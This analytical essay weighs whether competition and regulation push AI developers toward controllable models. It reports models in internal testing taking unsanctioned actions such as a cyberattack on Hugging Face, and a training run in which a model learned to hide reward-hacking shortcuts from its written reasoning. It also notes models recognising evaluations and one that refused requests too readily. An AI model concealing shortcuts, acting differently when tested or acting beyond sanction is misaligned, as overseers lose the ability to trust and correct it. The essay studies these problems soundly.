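OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this costs it money. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these doubts are at either company. But neither company disputed in its reply that the problem exists.

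If these doubts keep a model off the market, its developer loses sales because it can't control what it has built. That supports the counterclaim. Something similar had already happened in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slower growth that quarter largely on competition from Astra.

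Customers, however, had little to do with OpenAI's caution. Astra's hacking abilities would not have harmed most of them, and some would have liked to use those abilities. Customers had a more visible influence at Anthropic, which updated its Fable and Mythos models at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the update dealt with complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused requests too readily. These buyers wanted a model that did more of what they asked, so they were demanding steerability, which does not protect outsiders.

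### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer that can't safely sell a model may still use it internally. Staff at both companies have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use, according to Mills. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic already used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to sell, so safety wasn't necessarily the reason.

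When a developer uses its own model internally, no customer can compare the model with a rival's or cancel a subscription after it fails. The developer still has good reasons to want some control, because a model that ruins an experiment wastes the developer's time and computing power. It has weaker reasons to prevent harm outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

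Withholding a model from sale doesn't necessarily slow the race either, because staff can still use it for AI research, where the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up progress most. Not serving customers also frees computing power for that research. A developer could sell what the model produces, such as a mathematical proof or a new drug, without selling access to the model. Customers could check whether the proof was correct, but would learn almost nothing about whether anyone could control the model.

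Fortune quoted an insider who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. An executive can believe that a model is too dangerous to sell and also that falling behind would be more dangerous. Using the model inside the company without selling it seems to solve the executive's problem, but it removes the pressure from customers that was supposed to make the company careful.

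### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, and the model still did well. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on 4 November, so anyone can download and run it. A month later, it led all open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

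Moonshot kept its lead despite an alignment tax of 9.5 points, but the loss was in an ability that most buyers never use. A company that wants help with its accounts doesn't care whether the model can break into a bank, and would hardly have noticed the change. A similar loss in ordinary programming would have been a much better test of what competition allows. There is also no sign that anyone chose Kimi because this ability was removed.

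The safety gain was limited too. Kimi's predecessor scored 33% on the same test, so the new model was far better at hacking even after the removal. Moonshot also can't recall the weights, and people who download them can train the model further, including on the material Moonshot left out. The episode still shows that a developer can protect outsiders and stay competitive when the protection requires little sacrifice, and developers may have many such opportunities.

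### Why buyers may not see real controllability

Buyers can reward controllable AI only if they can recognise it. They mostly see how a model behaves in tests and demonstrations, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before it answers. A developer can improve both without making the model easier to control.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good score without doing the task properly. Google meant to penalise only the model's actions, but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody reading the reasoning would have thought the model had improved far more than it had. Google says this is why it doesn't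 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Tests can similarly mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved worse at other times.

Suppose one developer's model breaks an instruction once in 100 actions, whether or not anyone is testing it. A rival's model does so once in 1,000 actions when it recognises a test and once in 50 otherwise. The rival's model looks ten times better in the tests but is twice as bad in real use. A buyer who sensibly relies on the tests will choose the rival's model, even though it is less controllable.

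Buyers would probably discover a difference this large through use, but not a difference in very rare, severe errors. The developer may not know about those errors either. According to Mills, researchers find that the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, so even people with full access have less evidence for judging them.

The hopeful results depend heavily on what buyers can observe. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user knows how well each provider will serve her before she chooses. If buyers can't judge how controllable a system is, the worked example returns to its first case, in which speed decides the outcome and both developers rush. Buyers can see capability much more easily than control, so competition can then reward developers for capability that buyers notice and for the appearance of control.

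### What the voluntary accord leaves out

Independent testers could make it easier to see how controllable an AI system is. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so a buyer may learn only that an audit took place. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

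It also sets no limit on speed. Based on Gan's model, this may matter even if the audits lead to more safety work. If all three developers in the model raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because racing has become less dangerous. This leaves no computing power for serving customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas a common limit on speed with the same safety effort would cut it to about 4%.

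Some executives say they would accept such limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei has called for pacing frontier development. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may want rules for purely commercial reasons, since a rule that binds its rivals removes the pressure to cut corners to keep up.

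### What the bills in Congress would change

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A rushed model would then be worth less to its developer, because the regulator might keep it off the market. California's power to suspend Cruise's permits worked similarly. But unlike a robotaxi regulator, which can examine a crash, an AI regulator would often have to judge a model before anything had gone wrong, using tests with the weaknesses already described.

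Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the worked example, a regulator would take the place of the buyers who can see how much care a developer takes, and could consider harm to outsiders, which buyers have no reason to do. But if developers need approval only for release, they may find internal use more attractive. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how willing the regulator was to block a model.

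The SAFE AI Act would change the incentives most. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine models that customers never see. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so developers would bear more of the cost of the harm. Liability could work well for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the victim knows what happened and the developer can afford to pay.

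Liability is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe because, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, a company can't pay more than it has. In the worked example, a developer would have to bear a fifth of the harm to outsiders for being careful to be the better choice whatever its rival did. After a trillion-dollar disaster, it would owe $200 billion, twice the value of the prize, which the disaster would also have destroyed.

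The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to Gan's common rule, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would remove much of the reward for rushing, at least among the companies they bind. Chinese developers such as Moonshot train their models outside Congress's jurisdiction, and American companies would cite this in arguing against a limit. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, the length of the entire race in Gan's scenario.
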